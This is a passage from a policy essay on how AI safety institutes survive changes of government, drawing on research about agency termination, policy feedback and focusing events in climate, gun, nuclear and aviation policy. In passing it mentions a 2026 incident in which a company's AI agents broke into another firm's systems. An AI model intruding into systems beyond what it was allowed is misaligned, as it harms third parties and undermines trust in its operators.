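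Evidence from the United States also suggests that business is weaker when voters pay attention. In a study described in American Affairs, Mark A. Smith examined more than two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position. The Chamber tended to lose unless the public agreed with it, because the issues that unite American business often matter to voters too. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), Culpepper judged that quiet lobbying on issues with little public attention was still "alive and well", although politics has become noisier since his book was published.

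American climate policy is an awkward case for this theory. Global warming gets plenty of attention, yet fossil fuel companies have blocked or reversed much of the policy they disliked. Once a party's own voters agree with an industry, publicity threatens that industry less. Culpepper's finding is therefore a good reason to want public attention, but it doesn't show that a partisan fight is a good way to get it.

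### What happens after the alarm

Attention also fades by itself. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, observed that Americans rarely stay focused on any domestic problem for long, even when it is crucial and largely unsolved. He divided this pattern, which he called the "issue-attention cycle", into five stages. In the first, the problem exists but the public hardly notices it. In the second, people become alarmed and eager to solve it. In the third, they grow more aware of what real progress would require. Interest gradually declines in the fourth, and in the fifth the problem leaves the centre of public attention.

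*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested the theory and found that organisational activity peaked when public concern was greatest or immediately afterwards. If AI follows this pattern, governments will set up most of their AI organisations in a short period and then give them little attention.

An institute can shrink in that later period even if the government never cuts its budget. Suppose the government holds the budget at £100 million for five years. If prices rise by 3 percent a year, the money buys about 14 percent less at the end. If engineers' pay and computing costs rise by 10 percent a year, it buys 38 percent less. Throughout, the minister can truthfully tell parliament that the government has maintained the institute's funding.

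A political champion matters most at this point, because an opposition party that had made AI safety its cause would notice the 38 percent and point it out.

### Does silence at least leave no enemies?

People who fear polarization more can fairly reply that silence creates no organised opposition, so a later government can act without changing sides. This makes recovery faster, especially if the institute needs only money.

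But a government that is free to act may still have no plan and nobody pushing it to make one. Under polarization, the party that champions safety has the same seven-in-eight chance as the hostile party of governing at least once in three terms, and it can take office with draft laws and people who want to run the institute. If both parties have quietly demoted the subject, recovery depends on a warning strong enough to move politicians who have not thought about it for years.

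The comparison therefore depends on whether a clear warning comes before the worst harm. If it does, and governments respond quickly, cross-party silence may be safer. If the first clear warning is the catastrophe itself, a country with two opposed parties has an even chance of being governed at the time by the party that supports AI safety policy, while a country with silent parties has only the safety capacity that remained after both parties made the issue a lower priority. That capacity might still be useful, because a small group of good testers without a minister's support is better than an institute that a hostile government has closed.

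The objection also assumes that if no party opposes safety, nobody with power does. Climate policy gives reasons to doubt that.

### Opponents inside both parties

Mildenberger's *Carbon Captured* compares climate policy in Norway, the United States and Australia. Its argument follows his dissertation, *Fiddling While the World Burns* (2016), for which he interviewed 101 people, including former heads of state, ministers, union leaders and business executives. He found that climate change divided groups that were usually on the same side. Coal miners had different interests from teachers, and steelmakers from banks. Left-wing parties had ties to industrial unions that feared for their members' jobs, and right-wing parties had ties to companies that feared the cost. Mildenberger calls this the "double representation" of carbon polluters, because they had allies in government whichever side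 won.

In the countries where polluters had a lot of control over the details of climate policy, governments passed policies that suited them, with little political conflict. Where polluters had less control, governments proposed policies that would have cost them more, and the conflict was worse.

Norway is the first kind of country. It pioneered the carbon tax but systematically shielded politically connected industries from the cost. The New Republic's *Is The War On Carbon Unwinnable?*, an older article, reported that paper manufacturers paid less than a third of the oil sector's rate. The tax cost the country's largest paper company only about $200,000 a year, and one of its executives said the tax had no major influence on investment. Norway's emissions had risen 15 percent since 1990, although its economy had grown 70 percent.

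A lobbying researcher told Energi og Klima, a Norwegian energy and climate publication, that within LO, the main trade union federation, the unions closest to an industry decide the federation's policy on it. The two unions with the strongest ties to oil and gas don't have a majority, but the others won't overrule them because the two might leave and bring down the national system of wage bargaining. The researcher also said the oil industry knows it is safe as long as the Labour Party and the Conservatives agree on oil policy, whoever governs.

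During the pandemic, Norway gave its oil and gas industry a generous tax package despite its ambitious climate commitments. Bang, Hovi and colleagues interviewed Norwegian policymakers and union leaders to find out why. In *A Window of Adversity?*, they concluded that urgency had strengthened the industry, because politicians relied on it for information, legitimacy and quick implementation. A crisis can therefore entrench the interests that this kind of consensus already protects.

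Governments could depend on AI companies in a similar way after an incident, just as the outside analysts of the Hugging Face breach depended on OpenAI. But Norway's oil companies had not caused the pandemic and could ask for help as its victims. A company whose agents had broken into another firm's systems would have a harder time asking for sympathy.

American climate politics began with more agreement between the parties than people often assume. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Labor, Business, and the Political Barriers to Climate Action* (2021), a review of Mildenberger's book, unions and companies both worked against the Kyoto Protocol. The Global Climate Coalition, a business lobby, spent $13 million on a campaign about the treaty's costs, and the United Mine Workers joined coal companies in opposing climate action. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, backed the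 Byrd-Hagel resolution, which passed unanimously and effectively ended the country's chances of joining the treaty. Polarization can't have decided that vote, since no one in either party voted against the resolution.

Open conflict later came to dominate American climate policy. After carbon legislation failed, the Obama administration acted through executive orders and regulations. In Australia, Labor and the Greens enacted an emissions trading scheme that a conservative government later repealed. Fossil fuel wealth alone can't explain why Australia's parties split, because Norway has it too. Farstad (2016) compared the two countries because they are alike in significant ways, yet only Australia's parties polarized over climate change.

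Mildenberger's comparison shows drawbacks to both agreement and conflict. Agreement in Norway produced a climate policy with large gaps, but the country's carbon tax has survived several changes of government, while the policy that came out of conflict in Australia didn't last. Norwegian parties have still argued about climate policy, so the country was never silent in the way that a quiet demotion requires. The Norwegian result may look better to someone who wants an AI institute to exist in twenty years. But a lasting institute that spares the best-connected companies may be close to useless to someone who wants it to be able to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

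AI companies also may not have the same protection on both sides. A left-wing government may want AI investment to pay for public services, and a right-wing one may want it for growth and defence, so both have reasons to listen to developers. But oil unions defend oil because their members work in it, while many unions have the opposite interest in AI because it may replace their members. A left-wing party could find advocates for stricter rules among those unions.

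Such champions can come from more than one party. The researcher interviewed by Energi og Klima advised Norwegian climate campaigners to focus on younger members of parliament in Labour and the Conservatives, and on the leading figures in the union and employers' federations. He also thought Norway needed a green company as important as Equinor, the state-controlled oil company, so that politicians would hear from a rival industry with jobs and tax revenue.

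## The case that institutional design matters more than party alignment

The researcher who wanted Norway to have a green company as important as Equinor assumed that politicians seldom abandon a policy once enough people depend on it. A third view of AI safety policy starts from the same idea. It holds that whether a safety institution lasts depends less on party agreement about AI than on whether the institution is legally hard to close, has its own money and expertise, and does work that other organisations rely on.

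### Reforms that create their own defenders

Political scientists call the effect of a policy on later politics "policy feedback". It can protect what a law already does without helping anyone to extend it. Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, covers patients who vote and pays hospitals that lobby, so both groups soon object when a politician proposes to cut it. Patashnik and Zelizer call it a tremendous political success, but it did not lead to coverage for other groups, which some of its sponsors had hoped it would.

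Eric Patashnik's book *Reforms at Risk* examines why some reforms last and others erode. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008) explains that the book covers the hardest reforms to achieve, which serve the general public, lack powerful interest groups behind them, and often go against politicians' own incentives. AI safety policy fits that description well. According to Princeton University Press's summary, Patashnik argues that lasting reforms destroy the existing policy subsystem and change the politics around it.

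Airline deregulation is one of his cases. Until 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled American airlines' routes and fares. Congress then phased out those controls and closed the board in 1985. By then airlines had bought aircraft and built hub airports for the new market, and a company that wanted its old protection back had no agency left to ask. The 1986 tax reform was less durable. Congress removed many tax breaks in return for lower rates, but the committees that grant tax breaks and the lobbyists who ask for them remained, and new tax breaks followed.

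A testing institute creates few defenders of this kind. It pays no benefits, and its main product is a report that a small number of officials and engineers read. If the report prevents an accident, nobody can show that the accident would have happened. Some developers may value free outside testing, but the largest can test their own models. Developers also still decide when to release a model, as they did before the institute existed.

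A government could design an institute that more people would want to keep. Suppose a law let hospitals and banks buy only models that the institute had tested. Developers would hire staff to prepare for the tests, insurers might set premiums by the results, and companies whose models had passed would object if a new minister let rivals sell untested ones.

But defenders have interests of their own, as the history of Britain's Food Standards Agency suggests. *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism* (Greasley and Hanretty, 2016) describes how a Labour government set up the agency in 2000 after a decade of food scares. Large retailers had a stake in it because they needed customers to trust their food. After the 2010 election, the press reported that the new coalition might abolish the agency. It survived but lost responsibility for labelling, on which it had opposed the retailers,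 and for checking that food was what sellers said it was. When horse meat turned up in ready meals sold as beef, the National Audit Office and the chair of a parliamentary committee linked the scandal to those changes. An AI institute that relied on AI companies to defend it might likewise stay open but lose the work those companies disliked.

### How long American agencies last

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) provides the best-known evidence on legal form. It followed 426 US federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, using the government's official manual, which lists current agencies and closed ones. An agency counted as terminated if it disappeared along with its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. By the end of 1997, 251 of the agencies had been terminated. Lewis gives this as 62 percent, but 251 out of 426 is 59 percent, the figure in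 The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

Lewis then estimated which conditions raised or lowered an agency's hazard rate, the chance that an existing agency will close in a given year. He used a Cox proportional hazards model, in which each condition multiplies that chance by a fixed factor.

| Condition | Risk of termination, other things equal |
|---|---|
| Congress created the agency by statute, instead of the executive creating it | About half |
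| The president belongs to a different party from the president at the agency's creation | About 67 percent higher |
| One party controls both the presidency and Congress | About twice as high |
| The country is at war | About two and a half times as high |
| The agency has its own line in the budget | No clear difference |

Combining the first two rows gives the strongest figure for the design view. By Lewis's estimates, an agency with a statute and a hostile president faces about a fifth less risk than one with no statute and a friendly president.

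When one party takes the White House and Congress from the other, Lewis adds up the separate effects and gets a 236 percent increase in risk. But effects in this kind of model multiply, and multiplying his estimates gives almost five times the original risk. A statute that halves the risk would still leave it far above its original level.

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment by statute in 1972 to advise it on science and technology. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, they stopped the office's funding without repealing the statute, and it closed in 1995. An AI institute created by statute but without secure funding could fail in the same way.

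The wartime figure is a reason to doubt that an emergency would help. Lewis explains it by presidents moving agencies and functions around to mobilise for war. A government alarmed about AI might strengthen its testing institute, or it might break the institute up and send the staff to the defence ministry.

Lewis's sample excludes advisory commissions, research institutions, and offices too small to be listed in the manual, so it could easily have omitted a small testing unit inside a larger agency.

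### British ministers and the bodies they inherit

In Britain a party with a majority controls both the government and the House of Commons, so it can more easily abolish what its opponents built than an American president can. Greasley and Hanretty therefore expected hostile successors to abolish many of the bodies they inherited. They tracked 723 British public bodies that worked at arm's length from ministers between 1985 and 2008, and recorded 420 terminations, including mergers and replacements.

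The researchers measured the left-right distance between each government and the one that had created the body. This distance made no difference to the risk. Its hazard ratio, the number by which it multiplies the risk, was 1.001, where 1 means no effect. But legal form and purpose mattered. Executive bodies and non-ministerial departments, which generally have more staff and money, faced 0.54 times the risk of advisory bodies. Regulators faced half the risk of bodies that represent groups such as consumers. For technical bodies, which supply expertise, the ratio was 0.76, but that estimate was not statistically significant. An institute that tests models and advises ministers, but cannot order a company to do anything, looks more like a technical body than a regulator.

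Greasley and Hanretty suggest that governments may keep public bodies their rivals created to avoid retaliation, or that these bodies adapt enough to each new government to make abolition pointless. The second explanation would be bad for an AI institute's work, because the institute could survive a hostile minister by asking for fewer tests. Their result on parties rests on little evidence, because the governing party changed only once in the years they studied, in 1997.

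The next change came in 2010, when a coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats reviewed 901 public bodies. O'Leary (2015), in *Agency termination in the UK*, tested whether a body's age, its type and the party that created it predicted its survival. Bodies created under Conservative governments were no more likely to survive than those created under Labour. Type mattered most, and advisory bodies were nearly five times less likely to survive than others. O'Leary studied ministers' proposals, which they did not always carry out.

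He doubts that statutes explain the difference, since some advisory bodies were created by statute and others weren't. He thinks advisory bodies were easy to abolish. Most had no offices or staff of their own, and few people would protest the end of a committee on buying wine for government hospitality. Ministers could often keep the experts as a panel inside a department. A testing institute with engineers and computing contracts would be harder to close, but it also lacks clients who would fight for it.

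Statutes did slow the coalition government down, because it needed an act of Parliament to change or close statutory bodies, and the bill met long delays and several amendments. Even so, the coalition cut the number of public bodies by more than a third, according to the Institute for Government. When a Labour government began its own review in 2025, the BBC's *Ministers to review hundreds of public bodies* reported that ministers were considering a law to make it easier to scrap several at once. In a parliamentary system, then, a statute delays a body's abolition and prompts a public debate, but a government with a solid majority can still abolish the body if it cares enough.

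None of these British bodies is much like AISI, which sits inside a government department and has no statutory powers. Executive agencies, which carry out particular tasks for departments, are a closer match. In *The Politics of Agency Death*, James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied British executive agencies from 1989 to 2012 and found that ministers tried to make their mark by ending agencies that earlier ministers had created. Media attention to an agency made this more likely. Agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to close than those that met them, and the replacements performed no better. Agencies that relied less on the annual budget had some protection.

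The British studies are compatible if new ministers, as well as new parties, threaten these agencies. Even when the parties agree about AI, a prime minister can reshuffle the cabinet, and the new technology minister may want an institute with a different name and purpose. The finding on media attention also complicates the previous section's case against silence, because publicity that attracts defenders may also attract a minister looking for something to change.

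The survival of a body without statutory footing therefore depends heavily on the next few ministers, who can merge it, rename it or move its staff without a vote. Greasley and Hanretty argue that even a new name loses a body some of its reputation, because outsiders have to decide again whether to trust it. A testing institute needs that trust when it warns the public that a model is dangerous.

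An agency's age may add to its risk of closure. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, argue that politicians hesitate to close agencies because closure is irreversible and replacements are expensive. According to O'Leary, they found that the risk was low at first, rose between an agency's fifth and fifteenth years, and then fell. Institutes that governments founded around the Bletchley summit will turn five in late 2028.

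### Passing a law while few people are watching

People who want a statute still have to decide when to ask for one. In "The Rise and Importance of Secret Congress" (2021), Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias argued that the US Congress gets more done than most people think, largely on subjects that get little news coverage. Once a president makes a bill famous, members of the other party worry that passing it will give him a victory, and their own voters ask why they are helping. Members can bargain over the contents of a bill when it is obscure.

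The political scientists James Curry and Frances Lee supply much of the evidence for this kind of argument. In *The Limits of Party* (2020), they examined decades of lawmaking and found that most new laws still passed with support from both parties, even as the parties moved apart. Majority parties that tried to pass their agenda without the other party's support often failed.

That evidence is limited because it counts only laws that passed. A bill with only one party behind it usually falls short of 60 votes in the Senate and so never enters the count. The pattern also can't show that obscurity produced the agreement, since some subjects are obscure because nobody disagrees about them.

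If institutional design matters more than party alignment, advocates should design AI safety institutions to attract little political attention. Some people in online discussions of AI safety expect the issue to turn partisan by 2028 whatever advocates do, and would rather pass useful bills quietly before then. A few paragraphs in the annual defence bill could give a testing institute a legal duty to test frontier models, its own hiring rules and several years of funding. Few voters would notice, and neither party would have to defend the vote.

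Businesses would still notice a quiet law, though. If Culpepper is right that companies have more influence when the public isn't looking, such a law is likely to contain terms AI developers can accept. It might secure an institute's existence and budget, but it would be less likely to let the institute delay a release. After the events of 2026, it is also harder to keep any AI bill obscure. A prominent bill may still pass, as the TAKE IT DOWN Act did with the First Lady promoting it, but few safety measures are as easy to support as a ban on intimate deepfakes.

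### Waiting for a better law

The most prominent American safety groups have chosen almost the opposite approach. Leicht's *The Flood* describes their strategy as a bet that state laws and growing public interest in AI will improve the terms available in Congress, so they try to stop weak deals from becoming law.

He illustrates the strategy with the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages that Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, presented in 2026. The draft would have turned the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI into enforceable federal law, and strengthened and funded the American testing institute, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development. Safety groups forcefully rejected the draft. One of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran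 advertisements against Trahan that attacked the override and did not mention the safety provisions.

Leicht thinks the movement has staked too much on the strategy, though he doesn't call it unreasonable. The groups built a very broad alliance, including unions, child safety campaigners and populists, to stop Congress from overriding state laws. Such an alliance is good at blocking bills, but it can't easily switch to supporting a compromise because most of its members would never trade state laws for rules on frontier models. Leicht also worries that politicians who care about safety but disagree with the groups on other subjects may decide to leave AI alone after watching what happened to Trahan.

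Leicht admits that he liked the draft and that it was probably never going to pass. The second admission weakens his case about this bill. Suppose the draft had a 5 percent chance of becoming law, and a later law would be twice as good. Leaving aside any harm in the meantime, waiting would be better if the later law had more than a 2.5 percent chance. But that harm may be large, because the reason for the law is that models are becoming more dangerous. Attacks on early compromises may also lower the chance of the later law, which is Leicht's main point.

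OpenAI itself has since given the groups' argument some support by asking Congress for mandatory rules in September. Leicht's account of the 2026 elections is evidence against it. Political funds for and against regulation spent heavily on a Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, a supporter of AI safety rules, lost to Micah Lasher. Leicht says fights like this have led congressional leaders to encourage members to take no position on AI. More public attention could therefore leave safety with fewer sponsors in Congress, at least for a while.

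His remedy is to have more separate safety organisations, each able to speak to a different part of the political spectrum. If one fails or becomes associated with a party, the others can continue. This is also an argument about design, but it concerns the movement instead of the government.

### Who chooses the design

The weakness of the design view is that politicians choose the design. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, notes that Congress has often insulated agencies from the president on purpose, to limit his influence over a policy. A party that expects to lose power to a hostile successor has a reason to do this, so polarization might produce stronger safety laws than a quiet demotion would. In a quiet demotion, nobody has much reason to spend legislative time protecting an institute.

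This makes the survival studies harder to interpret. Suppose 90 senators support one new agency and Congress creates it by statute, while a president creates another by order because Congress won't act. If the first lasts longer, the reason may be the statute or the senators' support. Lewis accounted for later changes of party control but not for how much support each agency had at the start, so the true effect of a statute could be smaller than he estimated.

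Lewis himself concluded in 2002 that agency structure might be weak protection, because politicians closed agencies so often. He suggested that detailed instructions in the law, administrative procedures or budget rules might work better. He also observed that the government usually keeps a closed agency's functions. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it gave the remaining work to a new board in the Department of Transportation.

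Advocates of AI safety could use this by writing both the duty to test and the testing institute into law. A statute could require developers to submit frontier models for government testing before release. If a minister then closed the institute, another body would have to do the tests. Rebuilding after an incident would require staff and money, but not another legislative debate about whether to test.

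Developers would fight that law much harder than one that merely recognised an existing institute, because it could delay their products. A legislator would have to keep pressing for it through committee hearings, amendments and probably an election. Britain's Climate Change Act had supporters in all the main parties, but Leicht sees no "surefire political champion" for AI safety in Washington.

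## How shocks changed policy in fields where parties agreed and where they fought

A disaster can quickly draw legislators' attention to a safety problem they have ignored for years. People who fear polarization expect it to do more good where no party has a position to defend, while those who fear that both parties will retreat from an issue expect it to do more where somebody already has a bill and a reason to push it. The policy results of disasters involving guns, nuclear power, aviation and buildings don't fully support either view.

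### Policy windows and arguments about blame

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the usual starting point for this subject, describes American policymaking as three mostly separate streams: the problems officials notice, the proposals specialists are working on, and politics, which includes elections and the public mood. When an event or an election brings the streams together, a "policy window" opens. It usually closes soon, so anyone who starts drafting a bill after a disaster may finish too late. One of the people Kingdon interviewed compared advocates to surfers, who have to be in the water with a board before the big wave arrives.

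*After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) compares the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. The tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in March 1989, and the visible damage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spills. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later, and no member voted against the final version. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results. Its effects were intangible, and nuclear politics was already highly polarized.

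Those two explanations are hard to separate because Three Mile Island had both features. A break-in by software agents also leaves nothing like an oil-covered seabird to photograph, so if AI incidents lead to little reform in a polarized country, party conflict may not be the reason.

Interest groups also affect what happens after a shock. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that they often try to expand or contain an issue after an event. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia article, adds that such events work differently at different times and in different policy fields.

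Boin, 't Hart and McConnell, in *Crisis exploitation*, call the argument that follows a disaster a "framing contest". Some people treat the event as bad luck that calls for no change, some as a threat to existing policies they want to defend, and others as a chance to expose what is wrong with those policies. Everybody tries to avoid blame. After the AI incidents of 2026, for example, one politician could blame a testing contractor's mistake while another used the same report to argue for licensing frontier models.

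In *From Crisis to Reform*, Boin and 't Hart (2022) warn against too much optimism that crises will bring reform. Some do, but many don't, and they argue that the prospects depend partly on whose account of the crisis prevails. In a polarized field, each party's account can prevail among its own voters, so the same event may push policy in opposite directions.

### Mass shootings and American gun laws

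American gun laws show this happening. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) covers the 20,409 gun bills that the 50 state legislatures considered from 1990 to 2014, of which 3,199 became law. It matches the bills to 169 mass shootings, defined as incidents in which at least four people other than the attacker were unlawfully killed with a gun. It leaves out gang violence, other crimes such as robberies, and most killings within families. The study appeared in the Journal of Public Economics in 2020.

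The study used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in a state's gun bills after a shooting with the change over the same period in states that had no shooting. This comparison removes the effects of fixed differences between states and of anything that affected the whole country in a given year. It is valid only if shootings don't follow something else that also changes gun policy. The researchers tested 32 possible predictors of a shooting and controlled for unemployment, the only one with a significant link.

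A mass shooting raised the number of gun bills introduced in the state over the next year by about 15 percent, or 2.4 bills in an average state. The increase was larger when more people died and when the shooting got more publicity. Each extra hour of gun coverage on the three main television networks was associated with 13 percent more bills. Mass shootings caused about 0.13 percent of gun deaths, but each death in one had roughly as much effect on the number of bills as 125 ordinary gun homicides. That last estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that legislators respond much more to attention than to the total harm.

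The laws that passed depended on which party controlled the legislature. Under Republicans, the number of laws that loosened gun restrictions rose by 115 percent in the year after a shooting. Under Democrats, the number of laws that loosened or tightened restrictions did not change significantly.

The second half of that result is weaker than the first. Two people read a summary of each law to decide whether it loosened or tightened gun rules, and they agreed only 52 percent of the time. The analysis of direction uses 37 percent of the laws, and an effect on stricter laws could be too small to detect in that sample. Stricter laws did increase under both parties after shootings that killed ten or more people, but that estimate comes from only 11 combinations of state and year.

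Both sides of the gun debate had proposals ready and groups to promote them, but gun-control organisations had less than a tenth of the National Rifle Association's membership, and supporters of gun rights were more likely to write letters and donate money. Some may welcome a partisan fight over AI safety because it creates a champion, but the opponent could again be better organised. Safety groups already face a well-funded opponent in Leading the Future.

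Supporters of stricter gun laws can become better organised. Christopher Poliquin, one of the researchers, told UCLA Anderson Review that he expected them to be better informed after future shootings and readier to promote specific policies. But reform in a polarized field can keep provoking resistance after it becomes law. The same article reported that more than 400 cities and towns in 20 states had passed resolutions opposing enforcement of new gun restrictions.

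Voters punish Republicans somewhat after mass shootings. Yousaf (2021), in *Sticking to One's Guns*, found that a shooting lowered the party's vote share by 1.7 percentage points in the county where it happened, and found a similar effect when comparing successful shootings with failed ones. But a loss of that size in one county seldom threatens the party's majority in a state, and many Republican legislators have more to fear from gun owners in a primary.

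A very deadly shooting can still overcome this. In February 2018 a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. Three weeks later the state's Republican governor signed a law that raised the minimum age for buying a rifle to 21 and let courts temporarily take guns from people they judged dangerous. The next year Florida allowed teachers to carry guns in schools.

Congress took much longer. After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, a proposal to expand background checks got 54 votes in the Senate, six fewer than it needed. In June 2022, nine and a half years after Sandy Hook and a month after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Congress passed a narrower law that added checks for buyers under 21 and paid for state programmes like Florida's. Fifteen Republican senators voted for it. Senators who had kept working on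 the subject since Sandy Hook, such as Chris Murphy of Connecticut, could start negotiating within days of the Uvalde shooting.

### Fukushima in Germany and Britain

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused a major accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Germany and Britain were both thousands of miles away and had the same information, but Germany reversed its nuclear policy within months while Britain barely changed its own.

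German parties had fought over nuclear power for decades. A strong protest movement helped create the Green party in the early 1980s. In 2000 a government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with electricity companies to close each plant after 32 years of operation, and put the agreement into law in 2002. Angela Merkel, a Christian Democrat, became chancellor in 2005 in a coalition with the Social Democrats. According to RANE's *Nuclear Power in Europe After Fukushima* (2011), she had to keep the phase-out under that coalition but openly wanted to change it. In autumn 2010, with a new coalition partner, she extended the plants' lives by eight to 14 years. In a government poll that year, 63 percent of people opposed an extension and 25 percent favoured one.

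The accident came about five months later. Within a week Merkel suspended operations at the oldest plants for three months and appointed a commission on the ethics of nuclear power. On 30 June the lower house of parliament voted to close every plant by 2022. Uekoetter (2012) reports that 513 of the 600 votes were in favour and that the phase-out was the first German nuclear policy in a generation with support across the political spectrum. Most of the opposition came from the Left Party, which wanted a faster exit.

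Of these cases, this one comes closest to the recovery of a lost safeguard. One side had passed the phase-out and the other had weakened it. Parliament restored it less than four months after the shock and eight months after voting to weaken it. The new law largely went back to the 2002 policy, so the parties didn't need to invent a new one.

Merkel's Christian Democrats had electoral reasons to give way. *Climate policies after Fukushima* (Skea, Lechtenböhmer and Asuka, 2013) explains that the party's leaders feared losing votes in coming elections and losing the Greens as a possible coalition partner. Sixteen days after the Fukushima accident, the party lost Baden-Württemberg, a state it had governed since 1953, to a coalition led by the Greens. Fewer Germans also thought they needed nuclear power. In 1991, 60 percent expected it to be a major source of energy 30 years later, but by 2004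 only 26 percent did.

Britain had no comparable fight to revive. Labour had promoted new nuclear plants before it lost office in 2010, and the Conservatives continued the policy. The Liberal Democrats had opposed nuclear power in the 2010 election, but they then joined the Conservatives in government under a coalition agreement that allowed it, and they kept to that agreement after Fukushima. Environmental groups disliked nuclear power, but Greenpeace was campaigning mostly against coal and Arctic oil. In a poll the summer after Fukushima, 36 percent of people supported building new plants and 28 percent opposed it.

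The government asked the chief nuclear inspector, Mike Weightman, to review the safety of British plants. In his final report, in September 2011, he found no reason to reduce their operation. He recommended improvements such as checking that a site with several reactors could handle more than one emergency at once. Greenpeace called the report rushed and said its purpose was to approve new plants, but there was little public debate.

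Bernardi, Morales and colleagues (2018), in *The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies*, looked for a wider pattern in 12 established democracies, using news agency reports, opinion surveys, legislation, parliamentary records and newspaper editorials from the two years after the accident. They concluded that a shock is more likely to change policy when opponents of the existing policy protest intensely while both the public and major political allies support them. Intense protest is more likely when opponents can build on an existing debate and existing organisations.

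Germany met all of these conditions and Britain met almost none. But Bernardi and colleagues offer their conclusions as hypotheses for later research, and the two countries differed in many other ways. Skea and colleagues point out that Germany could trade electricity with its neighbours more easily and already had ambitious plans for renewable energy. They also think Britain, as a nuclear weapons state, was less anxious about nuclear risk.

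The German case gives some support to the view that a partisan fight is better than silence, because the Greens and Social Democrats had maintained a complete policy while they were out of power. The support is limited because most Germans already agreed with those parties. Merkel could therefore change sides without losing many of her own voters, an assurance that Republicans who supported gun control after a shooting did not have.

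Britain's narrow review and few improvements may have been the correct response to Fukushima if its safeguards were already sound. Its regulator was fairly independent before the accident, whereas in Japan the ministry that promoted nuclear power also regulated its safety. However, BusinessGreen's *Europe divided over nuclear power after Fukushima disaster* reported that British and French officials lobbied to weaken the safety checks that Europe planned after the accident.

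The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) found that safety requirements generally rose around the world after Fukushima, while national policies on nuclear power diverged. Some countries abandoned it and others continued to expand it. Technical rules can evidently improve without agreement on whether to use the technology. For AI, that might mean better security for test environments in countries that still disagree about licensing.

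In Japan, a nuclear reform with cross-party support outlasted a plan without it. In September 2012, Japan moved nuclear safety regulation out of the industry ministry under a law agreed by the governing party and its main rivals. That month the government also announced a plan to close all nuclear plants in the 2030s, but the full cabinet never approved it. The opposition won an election that December and dropped the plan but kept the new regulator. Even some phase-outs that became law have come under pressure. De Rougemont and Debiez (2026), who write for an anti-nuclear campaign group, report that some of the European countries that chose to phase out nuclear power are now hesitating.

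### The Boeing 737 MAX

Republicans and Democrats hardly disagreed about aircraft certification before 2018. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which decides whether a new aircraft is safe to fly, has for decades relied on manufacturers' employees to do part of the work. Under a programme it set up in 2005, a company such as Boeing could choose the employees who checked its designs on the agency's behalf. The practice saved public money and helped American companies bring aircraft to market, so both parties had reasons to like it. The Transportation Department's inspector general criticised the FAA's supervision of the programme in 2015, but few people outside the industry noticed.

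In October 2018 Congress went further and told the FAA to delegate approved tasks fully to these companies unless safety or the public interest required otherwise. The instruction was a small part of a long aviation law that passed the House by 398 votes to 23 and the Senate by 93 to 6. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia 24 days after the law was enacted, killing 189 people.

Flight-control software called MCAS caused the crash. It could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. The FAA had certified the 737 MAX in 2017, so the 2018 law can't have caused the crash, but the law does show which way policy was moving while nobody outside the industry was paying attention.

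The crash alone did not change that. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that the flaw, if left unfixed, could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. The United States grounded the model three days later, after most other countries had done so.

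Nobody in Congress had a bill ready. The House transportation committee investigated for 18 months, and relatives attended its hearings with photographs of the victims. In September 2020, the committee's Democratic leaders published a report that blamed Boeing's assumptions and secrecy and the FAA's weak supervision. Senior Democrats and Republicans then sponsored a bill together, and the House passed it in November without a recorded vote. It became law on 27 December 2020 as the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, part of a large package of government spending and pandemic relief.

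The act required the FAA to approve the employees who worked on its behalf. It made manufacturers disclose details of safety-critical systems such as MCAS, introduced penalties for managers who pressured those employees, and protected whistleblowers. It did not end delegation, because the FAA had far too few engineers to do all the work itself.

This case fits the view that when both parties have stayed silent on an issue, neither is committed to opposing reform. No party had to abandon a public position, and reform had support from both sides. But it came 26 months after the first crash, and 346 people had died by then. The delay arose partly because no proposal was ready and partly because it took time to find out what had gone wrong.

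The reform also weakened once attention moved elsewhere. The act gave manufacturers two years before any newly certified airliner would need a modern system for alerting pilots to faults. Boeing had not finished certifying two versions of the 737 MAX by then, so in December 2022 Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements. But the act also required a group of experts to review the safety culture at companies like Boeing. The experts criticised Boeing in February 2024, weeks after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. Their review was already under way before the blowout because the act had required it more than three years earlier.

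### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire at Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London, spread to the outside of the building and killed 72 people. The panels covering the building had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely.

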